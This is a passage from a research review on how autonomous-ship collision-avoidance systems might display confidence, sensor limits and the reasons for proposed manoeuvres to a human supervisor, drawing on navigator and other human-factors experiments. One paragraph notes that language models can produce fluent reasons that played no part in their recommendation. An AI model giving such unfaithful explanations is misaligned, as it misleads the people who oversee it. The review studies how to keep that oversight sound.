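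This makes sense because advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following unless the person finds a fault in it, and the label doesn't show where to look for one. In the same experiment, showing how the aid had calculated its advice did help students tell good advice from bad.

Confidence is more useful when a low value should reverse the decision. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. Pilots who saw the confidence change from case to case were less likely to accept wrong advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. However, some rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

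Showing confidence may also help people who are short of time. In other studies, where participants had a second task to do at the same time, alarms that distinguished "potentially too high" from "too high" improved performance. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people depend more on confidence when they have less time to check the advice. A supervisor of three ships has less time to check the advice for each, and could use confidence to decide which ship to look at first. Consistent with this, *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* found that in a task resembling naval radar, aids that directed people's attention were useful, but transparency did not improve performance.

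### Numbers, words and areas

It seems to matter little whether the system states its confidence as a number or a word. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two studies by Bartlett and McCarley in which an aid gave its certainty as a numerical rating, a ratio such as 39:1, or a percentage. None of the three formats improved people's use of the aid. Words are quicker to read, but the supervisor has to learn that "somewhat confident" means 60%.

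The evidence for drawing uncertainty on the map is stronger when the user has to judge where something is. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) tested 15 submarine officers who had to locate another vessel by sound, which gives its direction but not its distance. The officers had to decide when they knew its position well enough to hit it with a torpedo. Each used one display that showed the uncertainty as areas and lines, and another that listed possible solutions in a table. The probability of a hit was 0.80 with the areas and lines and 0.62 with the table.

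The less specialised officers did better with the areas than with the table, reaching 0.75, close to the experts' 0.84. The experts did equally well with either display. The areas also contained slightly more information than the table, so their shape may not explain the whole difference. Kirschenbaum and colleagues warn that with many vessels the areas could overlap and clutter the screen. On a ship, the display could draw areas only for targets that affect the manoeuvre.

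Showing probability graphically doesn't make up for a poor model of the sea. Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability*, found that people estimated range better with graphics than with words only when the ocean was noisy and the software modelled the conditions properly.

People can also misread areas that show uncertainty. In *Where Are You?*, participants who saw their possible location as a circle or a faded mark assumed they were at its centre. A supervisor might treat the middle of an error circle as the target's position and ignore the edge nearest own ship. Fading has a more serious drawback at sea, because it makes a doubtful target harder to see when the supervisor should be looking at it more closely. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error* describes a study in which most teachers found blur and colour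 confusing when they were used to show uncertainty in test scores.

The display could also draw several possible outcomes, as some hurricane forecasts do with a bundle of tracks. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* compared such bundles with a single shaded region and found that eye-catching features influenced how novices read both. With a bundle of predicted ship tracks, a supervisor might focus on the one that crosses own ship's bow. A short bar from the nearest to the farthest likely pass, with own ship marked on it, would show both the range of passing distances and the passing side. This suggestion is based on reasoning, and navigators would have to test it.

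### When the software is confident and wrong

The confidence figure usually comes from the same software as the answer, so one fault can make both wrong. The supervisor is then worse off than with no figure. The students in Tatasciore's study were least likely to reject wrong advice when the aid reported high confidence.

Tracking software estimates its own error from assumptions about sensor noise and how targets move. If those assumptions are wrong, the software may underestimate its error, as Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) warns that merging estimates from different sources can also produce false certainty if they share the same errors, because their agreement is mistaken for independent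 confirmation.

Software can also be right for a bad reason. *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) addresses detectors that recognise a vessel by its wake instead of its hull. Such a detector might give high confidence to a patch of disturbed water and miss a drifting boat, which has no wake. The paper's remedy is to train the software to give low confidence to a wake alone.

Unfamiliar weather is another difficulty. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of object detection on roads. One found that when conditions differed from those in training, the detector's mistakes were mostly missed objects. The other found that recalibration could improve the confidence figures in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Even calibrated figures cover only the objects the software has detected. The wooden fishing boat in the earlier example has no symbol on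 the screen, so it has no confidence figure either.

Designers can reduce this problem with checks that don't rely on the software's own estimate. One check is to compare predicted errors with actual ones, as Zhang and colleagues do to decide how far to trust a track. If the software calculates that 95% of new echoes will fall within 50 metres of their predicted positions, about two in 40 should fall outside. If ten do, the display should widen the error range or warn that the track is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, with targets that moved in straight lines, so it still needs testing against real traffic.

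Another check is whether present conditions resemble the training data. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) tested such a detector on an autonomous vessel during various manoeuvres and disturbances. The detector reports whether conditions are familiar and how confident it is in that result, so the supervisor would have to rely on a second confidence estimate to judge the first.

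The display can account for undetected boats by showing what the sensors should be able to detect. The IMO radar standard requires X-band radar, a common type, to detect a 10-metre boat without a radar reflector at 3.4 miles in clear conditions. It also requires the radar's manual to state how much rain and waves reduce performance. Software could combine these figures with the weather and the state of the cameras to display "small boats: detection likely within 1.5 miles". The supervisor would then know that there might be a small boat 3 miles ahead even if the screen shows nothing there.

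### What the figure should refer to

A confidence figure should refer to an outcome that matters to the supervisor. A system may report "best manoeuvre, 55%" only because two turns are almost equally good, yet the figure sounds alarming. This was roughly the case in the Caskade experiment, where confidence was lowest when left and right were hardest to separate, and wrong advice had no significant effect on the passing distance. On a ship, the same manoeuvre might have a 55% chance of being the best and a 99% chance of passing every vessel at more than a mile. The supervisor needs the second figure and the assumption behind it, such as "if the target holds its course".

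A confidence figure is worth showing when a low value would change what the supervisor does. Suppose the software is only 60% sure that a vessel 6 miles away is fishing, which affects who must give way. The supervisor has time to use another camera or call the vessel by radio. If the same doubt remains at 2 miles, it is safer to assume that own ship must keep clear and to check that the planned manoeuvre will keep it clear.

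## The basis of a proposed manoeuvre

A supervisor may know that a turn will almost certainly keep own ship clear without knowing what the turn is for. In the crossing encounter used to explain ARPA, own ship steers north at 12 knots, and a westbound ship 8 miles to the north-east is on a collision course with it. Suppose the collision avoidance system proposes a turn to 030. A supervisor who asks why could mean any of six things.

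| Part of the explanation | What the display could show | Use to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Action and timing | Turn to 030 now, keep 12 knots, return to 000 in 25 minutes | Restates the plan |
| Target | Westbound ship, 8 miles, bearing 045; collision in 28 minutes without a turn | Can expose a reaction to the wrong ship or a false echo |
| Rule | Crossing, in sight, target to starboard: Rule 15, own ship gives way | Can expose a misread encounter; "Rule 15" alone restates the plan |
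| Constraints | Pass at least 1 mile off; deep water to starboard; no other traffic | Can expose a missing or outdated constraint |
| Alternatives rejected | 015: passes at 1.0 mile, a small turn to notice. 330: crosses ahead. 9 knots on 000: passes at 1.1 miles | Can expose a good option that the software missed or wrongly ruled out |
| Expected result | Own ship passes astern, 2.1 miles off, in 22 minutes if the target holds course and speed | Can expose a wrong calculation, or a prediction that isn't coming true |

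The supervisor can use an item to find a mistake only if there is something to compare it with. The expected result is the easiest to check, because a trial manoeuvre on the radar should give the same 2.1 miles. A line such as "safest manoeuvre under the COLREGs" is the hardest, because the software would show the same words whether it was right or wrong.

Citing a rule is useful to the supervisor only if the system also shows the facts that make the rule apply. Rule 15 applies to vessels in sight of one another. When fog prevents them from seeing each other, Rule 19 applies, and neither ship has the right to stand on. A turn to 030 may still be sensible, but the westbound ship may turn as well, so the prediction that it will hold its course is less reliable. A supervisor ashore who reads "in sight" and knows that the area is foggy has found an error they would not have seen from "Rule 15"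 alone.

### Mapping the courses and speeds that lead to collision

A list of rejected alternatives can cover only a few of the available courses and speeds, but a diagram can show them all. The software works out which combinations of course and speed would take own ship too close to the target, and colours them. Researchers call the coloured region a velocity obstacle. *Measuring Ship Collision Risk in a Dense Traffic Environment* compares this region with the velocities that a ship can reach, building on a 1981 idea called "room for manoeuvre".

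The calculation reverses the one that gives the CPA. Subtracting the target's velocity from own ship's gives own ship's motion relative to the target. If R is the smallest acceptable passing distance and d is the present range, own ship will pass too close when that motion points within arcsin(R/d) of the line joining the two ships. With R at 1 mile and d at 8, the angle is 7.2 degrees either side. Because both ships are doing 12 knots, each degree that own ship turns swings the relative motion by half a degree, so every course within about 14 degrees of north is unsafe at that speed.

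| Own ship's speed | Courses that pass within 1 mile of the target |
|---|---|
| 9 knots | 287 to 357 |
| 12 knots | 346 to 014 |
| 15 knots | 359 to 023 |

The map can show dangerous combinations of course and speed that single trials miss. Turning to 330 at 12 knots clears the target by 2.1 miles, and slowing to 9 knots on 000 clears it by 1.1 miles. Doing both brings the ships within 0.15 miles of each other, though an officer might reasonably expect the combination to give more clearance than either change alone. A trial manoeuvre would show this only if the officer thought to try that combination.

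### Reading, accepting and overriding the proposal

*A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses such a map to link the software and its operator. It compares 14 kinds of collision avoidance algorithm by which of five things each could show a person: one safe manoeuvre, the best manoeuvre, several manoeuvres to choose from, the whole safe region or the whole dangerous region. Only velocity obstacle algorithms could fully show all five.

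The horizontal axis of their display shows the change of heading, with port on the left and starboard on the right, and the vertical axis shows the change of speed. The centre marks the ship's current heading and speed. Manoeuvres in the red areas lead to a collision, those in the blank areas are safe, and an asterisk marks the one the software has chosen. The shape of the red area also allows for the time a ship takes to respond, using a method from *Generalized velocity obstacle algorithm for preventing ship collisions at sea* (Huang, Chen and van Gelder, 2019). The 2020 version extends that method to ordinary ships, which can't directly control how far they slide sideways in a turn.

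An operator first looks at the centre. If it lies in red, the ship has to act because of the target that produced that red area. The operator then checks where the asterisk is. If the operator does nothing, the ship carries out the proposed manoeuvre. To override it, the operator picks another point in the blank area, and an alarm sounds if the chosen point is in red.

In the paper's two-ship simulation, own ship had to give way to a vessel crossing from starboard, but the software proposed turning the wrong way, to port. The automatic mode is designed to ignore the COLREGs and look for a safe manoeuvre close to the present course and speed. Huang and colleagues leave the rules to the operator. They argue that the software could easily be barred from this turn, but that the COLREGs don't list every permitted action in more complicated traffic. When the simulated operator entered a turn to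 starboard instead, the system kept to it.

The map has the same weakness as a ranking by CPA alone. In the crossing encounter, it gives no reason to prefer 014 to 346, the nearest safe courses at 12 knots. A designer could hatch the safe courses that cross ahead of the target, so the operator sees at once that 330 is clear of the target but doubtful under Rule 15.

The map can also show the operator a safe manoeuvre that the software has missed. The automatic mode replaces the curved edge of the red area with a straight line to keep its calculation manageable, which cuts off some of the safe region. In a tight situation, it may find no solution even though the operator can see a blank patch on the screen.

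Huang and colleagues suggest that operators could delay the manoeuvre until the software's risk measure reaches 1, when no safe solution remains. This is hard to accept because Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to act early. The measure is better used as a warning that the options are running out. Treating a supervisor's inaction as acceptance is also risky, since the system can't distinguish a supervisor who agrees from one who hasn't looked. They tested the design only in simulation, so nobody yet knows how easily navigators can read it in traffic.

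### What navigators asked for

In two simulator studies, researchers gave navigators a proposed manoeuvre with little or no explanation, then asked what was missing. In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), which suggests a change of course or speed and can "play ahead" by animating the predicted traffic on the electronic chart. Nineteen Swedish navigators took part, seven of them final-year students. They worked on three linked bridges, each controlling one ship, through three scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without. The researchers then interviewed them in groups.

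The participants valued playing ahead most in AIM. It let them see how a manoeuvre might unfold and when own ship could return to its route, and several described it as an advanced trial manoeuvre. They also called AIM a black box and wanted to know how and why it arrived at its suggestions, although they recognised that more information could overload them. Some wanted ships to exchange routes, because AIM assumes that every other vessel will hold its course and speed.

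Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, set a task closer to supervision. Seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, played operators responsible for eight ships. When a ship needed attention, they went to its simulated bridge, where a dotted red line on the electronic chart showed a suggested route. They had as little as 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre, and the autopilot would follow the line unless they intervened. In four of the eight scenarios, the suggested route was safe but not the best available.

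The students rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87 out of 100, and their comfort with relying on it for critical decisions at 44. Their requests cover most of the six parts of an explanation.

| Request | Students who made it |
|---|---|
| A way to run the situation forward and see the outcome | 7 |
| The COLREGs rule applied, and why the system considers the manoeuvre correct | 4 |
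| Which ships the system took into account | 3 |
| Several manoeuvres in order of preference | 2 |

Nobody had to ask what the action was, because the line already showed it. In simple encounters the line was often enough, because the students could work out the reason from the traffic and the COLREGs. It was not enough in a scenario with two ships approaching from starboard. The route passed astern of the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second, but it appeared to turn to port and pass ahead of both. A line on a chart shows where own ship will go but not where the other ships will be when it gets there. Running the situation forward shows their positions as well.

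These requests come from 26 people, many of them students, and all the participants in the AIM study were men trained in Sweden. Wanting information doesn't prove that it would improve decisions. But both groups put prediction first, and a supervisor can check a prediction more easily than any other part of an explanation.

### When the stated reason is not the cause

An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives actually affected the choice. People are poor judges of this. In Madsen's study, an experienced navigator drew routes beforehand, which were then presented to students as a system's suggestions. The students gave a rating of 59 out of 100 for how easy it was to understand how the system had arrived at them. They had supplied the reasons themselves, perhaps correctly, but they could just as easily have felt they understood if their reasons had been wrong.

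A supervisor can often approve a single turn without knowing why the software chose it, by confirming that 030 leads to a 2.1-mile pass. The reason matters a great deal for what happens next, however. Suppose the software hasn't detected the westbound ship and is turning to avoid a false echo dead ahead. The turn happens to clear both, but when the echo disappears, the software turns back to 000 and the collision course. If the display had accurately shown which target prompted the turn, the supervisor would have had time to notice the mistake.

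If a planner scores its options, designers can build the explanation from the scores. Jose and colleagues did this with a planner that simulates many combinations of course and speed, adds up seven costs for each and picks the lowest total. Their software compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative, finds the cost on which the chosen one has the largest advantage, and states that advantage in a short sentence. These invented figures, reduced to three costs, show how this would work in the crossing encounter.

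| Cost | 030 | 015 | 330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Departure from the planned course | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The biggest advantage of 030 over 015 is its lower collision risk, so the display would give the two passing distances, 2.1 miles for 030 and 1.0 mile for 015. The only advantage of 030 over 330 is better compliance with the rules, so the display would cite Rule 15. Both explanations are faithful to the planner's calculation, because the planner would have chosen 015 without the collision cost and would not have ranked 030 above 330 without the COLREGs cost.

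They are also one-sided. The method considers only costs on which the chosen manoeuvre does better, so it can never report that 015 would keep the ship closer to its route. It also doesn't show that the designer penalised breaches of the rules heavily and detours lightly. One more line, "015 stays closer to the route", would add the main point against the proposal. A supervisor who knows that the ship is short of sea room might give that point more weight than the planner did.

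### Reasons from learned systems

A learned system has no such list of costs to display. In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) trained one by deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in simulation. One neural network, the actor, chooses the rudder angle, and another, the critic, estimates how well that choice will turn out. An ordinary critic gives a single score, but theirs gives separate scores for progress towards the next waypoint and for each nearby ship. A display can then show how dangerous the system rates each ship. They also trained the system to indicate how much attention it gives each ship, and they combine danger and attention to show which one it is trying to avoid.

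In the crossing encounter, this would identify the westbound ship as the target that prompted the turn, which many learned systems cannot do. But the danger scores come from the critic, while the actor chooses the steering. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, so the two should usually agree, though nothing guarantees this in an unfamiliar situation. The researchers partly address this problem by examining how much the actor's choice raises the critic's score. They also trained the actor to steer straight when turning gains nothing, so a turn should bring some improvement.

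The rule is harder to explain faithfully. The training rewards depend on heading for the waypoint and keeping other ships out of a zone around own ship, which extends farther to starboard than to port. The COLREGs are not part of the rewards. If this system turned to 030 and a designer labelled the turn "Rule 15", the label would correctly describe the manoeuvre but not the reason for it. An accurate display would show "complies with Rule 15" rather than "turning under Rule 15", which suggests that the system will also follow the rule next time.

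The problem is more obvious with language models, which can produce a fluent reason for any recommendation, even if that reason played no part in it. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes a system in which a large language model calls other tools for data, assembles the results into a prompt and recommends how to avoid collisions. In such a system, it is safer to display the figures returned by the tools than the model's account of how it used them.

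Designers can test a stated reason whatever kind of software produced it. If the display gives the westbound ship as the reason for the turn, the system can delete that ship from its input and run the calculation again. If it still proposes 030, the stated reason is wrong or incomplete. Yoshioka and Hashimoto reject explanation methods that depend on many altered inputs because they require too much computation in real time, but checking one stated reason takes only one extra run. The test can miss a valid reason when two ships would each justify the same turn, because removing either leaves the proposal unchanged. The system then has to remove both together.

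### Good reasons for bad advice

Even a faithful explanation could do harm by making wrong advice more convincing. If the software has misjudged the westbound ship's course, it can still explain clearly and accurately how it reasoned from that error. Osaka Metropolitan University's 2025 announcement of the journal publication of Yoshioka and Hashimoto's work says Hashimoto hopes such explanations will "earn the trust of maritime workers", but that trust is useful only when the advice is sound.

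Navigators who used AIM also feared that some officers would stop thinking for themselves. In a later experiment with transparency layers, Madsen and colleagues noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. AIM's users also judged its suggestions partly by first impressions. Those who disagreed with AIM early in a scenario quickly dismissed it, while those who had agreed with it at first tended to be more tolerant when they later disagreed. If a system is right three times in simple traffic, navigators may therefore be more tolerant of a bad fourth suggestion.

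None of this is a direct test, which would need explained advice that is sometimes wrong. The students on the simulated bridges received some poor routes, but without stated reasons. Two of them reported that no suggestion had been misleading (the published answers add up to eight for seven people, so the count is uncertain). *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* added explanations, but only to correct advice. After seeing the assistant's advice, most of its respondents didn't change their intended action. This gives some reassurance that they weren't obeying blindly, but not much, because their own decisions already generally matched the expected ones. Their trust was also almost identical in a simple encounter and an ambiguous one, where more caution might have been expected.

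That survey's explanations gave importance scores for "speed" and "rudder". Such a score may be accurate, but a navigator has nothing to check it against. It still makes the advice look calculated, and this kind of explanation is the most likely to persuade people wrongly.

Some evidence suggests that seeing the reasons for advice can help people resist it. In Tatasciore's experiment with uncrewed vehicles, showing students how the aid had calculated its advice helped them tell good advice from bad. In a maritime study, Jose and colleagues showed four experienced officers four explained proposals each, and the officers accepted 12 of the 16. Three of the four officers refused the proposal for a situation with two head-on encounters, because they wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that departed from the rules. They evidently still used their own judgement after seeing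 the explanation, although they could pause and rewind the video, which a supervisor on watch can't do.

As a safeguard, three of the four officers also wanted to choose the alternative for comparison themselves. In the crossing encounter, a supervisor who would have turned to 040 could enter that course and see both results side by side. Turning to 040 at 12 knots gives a passing distance of 2.7 miles, compared with 2.1 miles for the proposal. Choosing the alternative requires the supervisor to form an opinion before reading the software's reasons. If the supervisor's choice then differs from the software's, that is a reason to check the data both depend on.

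## How much to show: what the experiments found

Sensor status, confidence and reasons have to share one screen, and the supervisor has to read everything on it. To find out how much people can use, researchers give them the same automated system but vary how much of its workings the display shows. They then compare situation awareness, task performance and mental workload, which is the attention and effort the work demands.

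More information usually helps people understand the system, but it has drawbacks. Navigators took longer to understand a collision avoidance system's plan when they could also see its reasoning. Operators in a simulated nuclear control room noticed fewer problems in the plant when they had extra screens about the automation.

### Thirty-four navigators and four levels of transparency

The most direct evidence for ships comes from van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The group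 based these levels on the layers it had derived from its task analysis.

| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Improved | Got worse |
| Mental workload | Did not increase | Increased |
| Time to understand the system's decisions and planned actions | Increased when the display showed the reasoning | Increased |

When the display also showed the system's reasons, navigators specifically needed more time to understand what the system had decided and what it would do next. A supervisor usually needs the plan first, so the delay affected the most urgent information. The time alone doesn't show whether the extra detail distracted the navigators or they were using it to check the plan.

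The delay matters more when there is less time to act. Suppose, for illustration, that the reasoning adds 15 seconds. In the crossing encounter used earlier, the ships get about 130 metres closer in that time, which makes no difference with 28 minutes left. But the students who supervised eight ships in Madsen's simulator sometimes had only 60 seconds before a ship had to manoeuvre, and 15 seconds would have been a quarter of that. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care when applying transparency to time-critical work.

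Navigators had more to read but reported no extra workload. One likely reason is that a good display saves mental work. When the system marks a target in red, the navigator doesn't have to deduce which ship it is avoiding. Navigators may also have taken more time instead of making more effort. If so, workload could rise when a deadline keeps a supervisor from slowing down.

Complex traffic normally made the system harder to understand, but transparency also cancelled out this effect on level 2 of situation awareness (understanding what things mean). It did not cancel out the extra workload or the longer reading time. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because reasons are most useful in heavy traffic, when the supervisor is likely to have the least time to read them.

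Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision. The experiment supports only part of this claim. The navigators interpreted displays rather than watching a ship for hours and deciding whether to overrule the system. The group also left technical failures out of the traffic situations it prepared for these displays. So there is good evidence that transparency helps navigators understand a working system, but much less that it helps them notice when the system fails.

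### Navigators like predictions but may become passive

In the earlier study by Madsen and colleagues, the students who saw only a suggested route all asked for a way to simulate how the situation would develop. In later experiments, the team gave nautical students and licensed navigators several transparency layers in a ship simulator. The layers used labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of what the system was doing and why.

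The researchers measured situation awareness with a standard technique that interrupts the simulation to ask factual questions about it, such as which vessel will pass closest. This tests what people know, unlike a questionnaire that asks how well they think they understood the situation.

Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3, foreseeing what will happen next. But the layers did not improve awareness equally across the three levels, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

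A layer could plausibly help with one level and harm another. A supervisor watching an animation of the next 20 minutes may foresee the planned encounter very well but miss a new vessel that appears on the radar. The animation may also explain some of the passivity, because it lets navigators approve the software's version of an encounter without forming the opinion they would have formed by working out for themselves where the ships will meet.

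Passive supervision is hard to detect. If the system proposes 50 good manoeuvres and the supervisor approves all 50, the record looks the same whether or not the supervisor checked them. The difference appears only when a proposal is bad. Supervisors' preferences are therefore a weak guide to design, since the layer they enjoy most may be the one that lets them stop thinking. This is a reason to test predictions with some wrong proposals, not to remove them, since a supervisor can check predictions against the radar.

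### Seventeen earlier experiments

Before these maritime experiments, most of the evidence came from military robots and drones. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,575 articles and found 17 that had tested the effects of transparency in safety-critical work. Nine were military, and none was about navigating ships. The results depended partly on what participants had to do.

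| Participants' task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the system's proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, with mixed results | No change | Usually better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones; no consistent effect on speed |
| Supervise, and take over when necessary | 5 | Improved or unchanged | Lower in most | Usually better, but worse in one nuclear experiment |
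| Only watch | 6 | No clear effect | Mixed | Measured in one study, which found no effect |

A ship's supervisor does all three tasks at different times. On a quiet night in open water, the job is mostly watching. The evidence for transparency is weakest for this task, partly because it is hard to measure the performance of people who have nothing to do. The evidence is stronger for moments when the system proposes a manoeuvre or the supervisor has to take over.

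The mixed result in the first row comes from a study that measured awareness with factual questions and with participants' ratings of their own awareness. Transparency improved the answers but not the ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than awareness itself. A shipping company that asks its officers whether a new display helps them understand the system could therefore get a misleading answer.

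Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, participants supervised a robot that explained itself in sentences. The less transparent version reported what it had seen and how it was turning. The more transparent one added that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision", which most people would have guessed. Participants' awareness did not improve, and the researchers attributed the extra workload to the additional reading. A line on a ship's display that reads "turning to avoid collision" would probably also add reading without improving awareness.

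The review has several weaknesses. Twelve of the studies used people with no experience of the job, typically students. Only four used people with relevant experience, who in two cases were car drivers. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. All 17 studies also made the display more transparent by adding each layer to the ones before it, so if people did best with the plan, the reasons and the predictions together, nobody could tell whether the plan and the predictions alone would have been enough.

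*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, a later master's thesis from the University of Adelaide, concludes that greater transparency can improve how well people and target-identification software perform together, and that it helps build trust in the software. But identifying a target is only one of the tasks involved in avoiding it.

### Extra screens in a nuclear control room

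The most serious warning comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with experienced, licensed crews operating a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

The first two experiments dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers and protection systems. The more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, with extra displays for detail and spoken messages about what the automation was doing. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with these displays responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations in the plant, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex. They rated their own awareness higher only in the second experiment, where the messages explained why equipment had failed as well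 as what had failed.

In the third experiment, a software agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. Operators in the less transparent condition had to work out what it was doing from the plant's instruments. The others also had two screens that showed the agent's past and current actions, the step it had reached and any alerts. The screens did not improve awareness, workload or the achievement of goals. Operators who had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its systems less often.

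Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to agents. But the third experiment both gave the automation a bigger job and moved the information about it to separate screens, so the experiments can't show which change mattered more. The 2022 review suggests that operators lacked the capacity to monitor the plant and the agent together, and that the separate screens drew their attention away.

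A collision avoidance system resembles the agent in the third experiment, because it takes over a whole job that officers used to do. Van de Merwe's displays resemble those in the first two, because they put much of the information on the radar picture, next to the ships it concerns. This is a good reason to mark a target on the radar instead of describing it in a separate window. A supervisor reading a list of the software's actions is not looking at the traffic, and a small boat the software has missed will not be on the list.

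### Agents that were sometimes wrong

A supervisor's most important task is catching bad plans, and researchers can test this only if the system makes mistakes. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants gave orders to a team of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the researchers made the agent err in three of every eight.

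Performance and trust increased with transparency, but workload and response time did not. This is a better result than van de Merwe's, since participants made better decisions without taking longer.

The kind of mistake the agent made probably helped participants notice it. The agent went wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions. A participant who knew that information and could see the agent's reasons could spot the conflict between them. The supervisor in the earlier example, who hears by radio that a dredger has left the channel, is in a similar position. After a camera failure, however, the supervisor may know nothing that contradicts the software's reasons.

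The agent's first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight, and people who see that many errors have good reason to keep checking. A collision avoidance system fit for service should fail far less often. The 2022 review describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely a supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. An experiment with frequent errors may therefore overestimate how well a display will work on a ship, where a supervisor might see hundreds of good manoeuvres before a bad one.

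### When more reasoning encouraged complacency

Transparency can also encourage people to accept bad advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Each group saw one of three levels of the agent's reasoning. The researchers looked for signs of complacency, including how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

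In the first experiment, participants had information about the convoy's current route but not about the alternative. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. At the highest level, however, the agent added information that made the situation ambiguous. Complacency rose again, performance fell, and participants' trust matched the agent's reliability less closely.

The amount of information may not have been the only problem, because the additional information was also harder to interpret. Suppose a system displays "Turning for the westbound ship", which the supervisor can check. If it adds "possible echo ahead, last detected four minutes ago", the supervisor may be unable to tell whether the echo has gone or whether it affected the turn. Someone who can't resolve that doubt may leave the decision to the software. A clear extra fact, such as the distance at which the westbound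 ship will pass, might not have this effect.

This makes uncertainty difficult to display, because the supervisor sometimes needs doubtful information. Hiding the possible echo would be worse than showing it. The display could also show whether the doubt affects the decision, for example "possible echo ahead; the turn clears it either way".

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. Differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues infer that giving people more information about their surroundings may reduce some of the harm done by confusing explanations. On a ship, traffic along the proposed track should therefore be as easy to see as traffic along the present one, so that the supervisor can judge both tracks directly and depend less on the software's explanation of its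 choice.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistent use of the word "transparency". Many of the experiments used Chen's three levels (plans, reasons and predictions). In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found that designers had interpreted these levels inconsistently, putting the same kind of information at different levels in different displays and sometimes even within a single design. Two experiments on "level 2" could therefore have tested different things.

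They also found stronger evidence for better task performance and trust than for better awareness, where the effects were sparse and weak. They recommend adding a baseline condition with no transparency. Without one, an experiment can show that adding reasons to the system's plan helps people, but not whether seeing the plan alone is any better than seeing nothing of the system's workings.

The time available is another likely cause of the differing results. People who have unlimited time to study a display can absorb an extra layer of information by taking longer, but people who are also running a plant or steering a ship have to take attention away from that work. The extra information may therefore lead to slower reading in one experiment and missed deviations in another, even if it takes the same effort to absorb.

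The largest difference is in what counts as success. Understanding a system and catching its mistakes are separate abilities, and a display could improve one while harming the other. A supervisor who has read why the software is turning to starboard would do well on a test of understanding, but might still approve the turn if the software had failed to detect a boat on that side. Neither reading times nor questions about the system's reasoning would show whether the supervisor catches such mistakes.

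A useful test has to count the good manoeuvres a supervisor stopped as well as the bad ones that got through, because someone who rejects every proposal catches every mistake. The experiments with simulated drones counted both kinds of error in responses to proposals, and transparency reduced both in most of the experiments that measured them. A comparable test for ships would need moving traffic, a real deadline, more than one ship to watch, and a system that fails rarely and without warning. It would also need failures that leave the plan looking normal, such as a lost camera. The experiments with navigators didn't meet all these conditions, so the case for showing reasons at sea depends partly on results from other kinds of work.

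### How little a designer can safely show

Because extra information has drawbacks, designers are sometimes right to hide the automation altogether. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which corrects a skid without telling the driver how. The driver has no part in the correction and would gain nothing from continuous updates on it.

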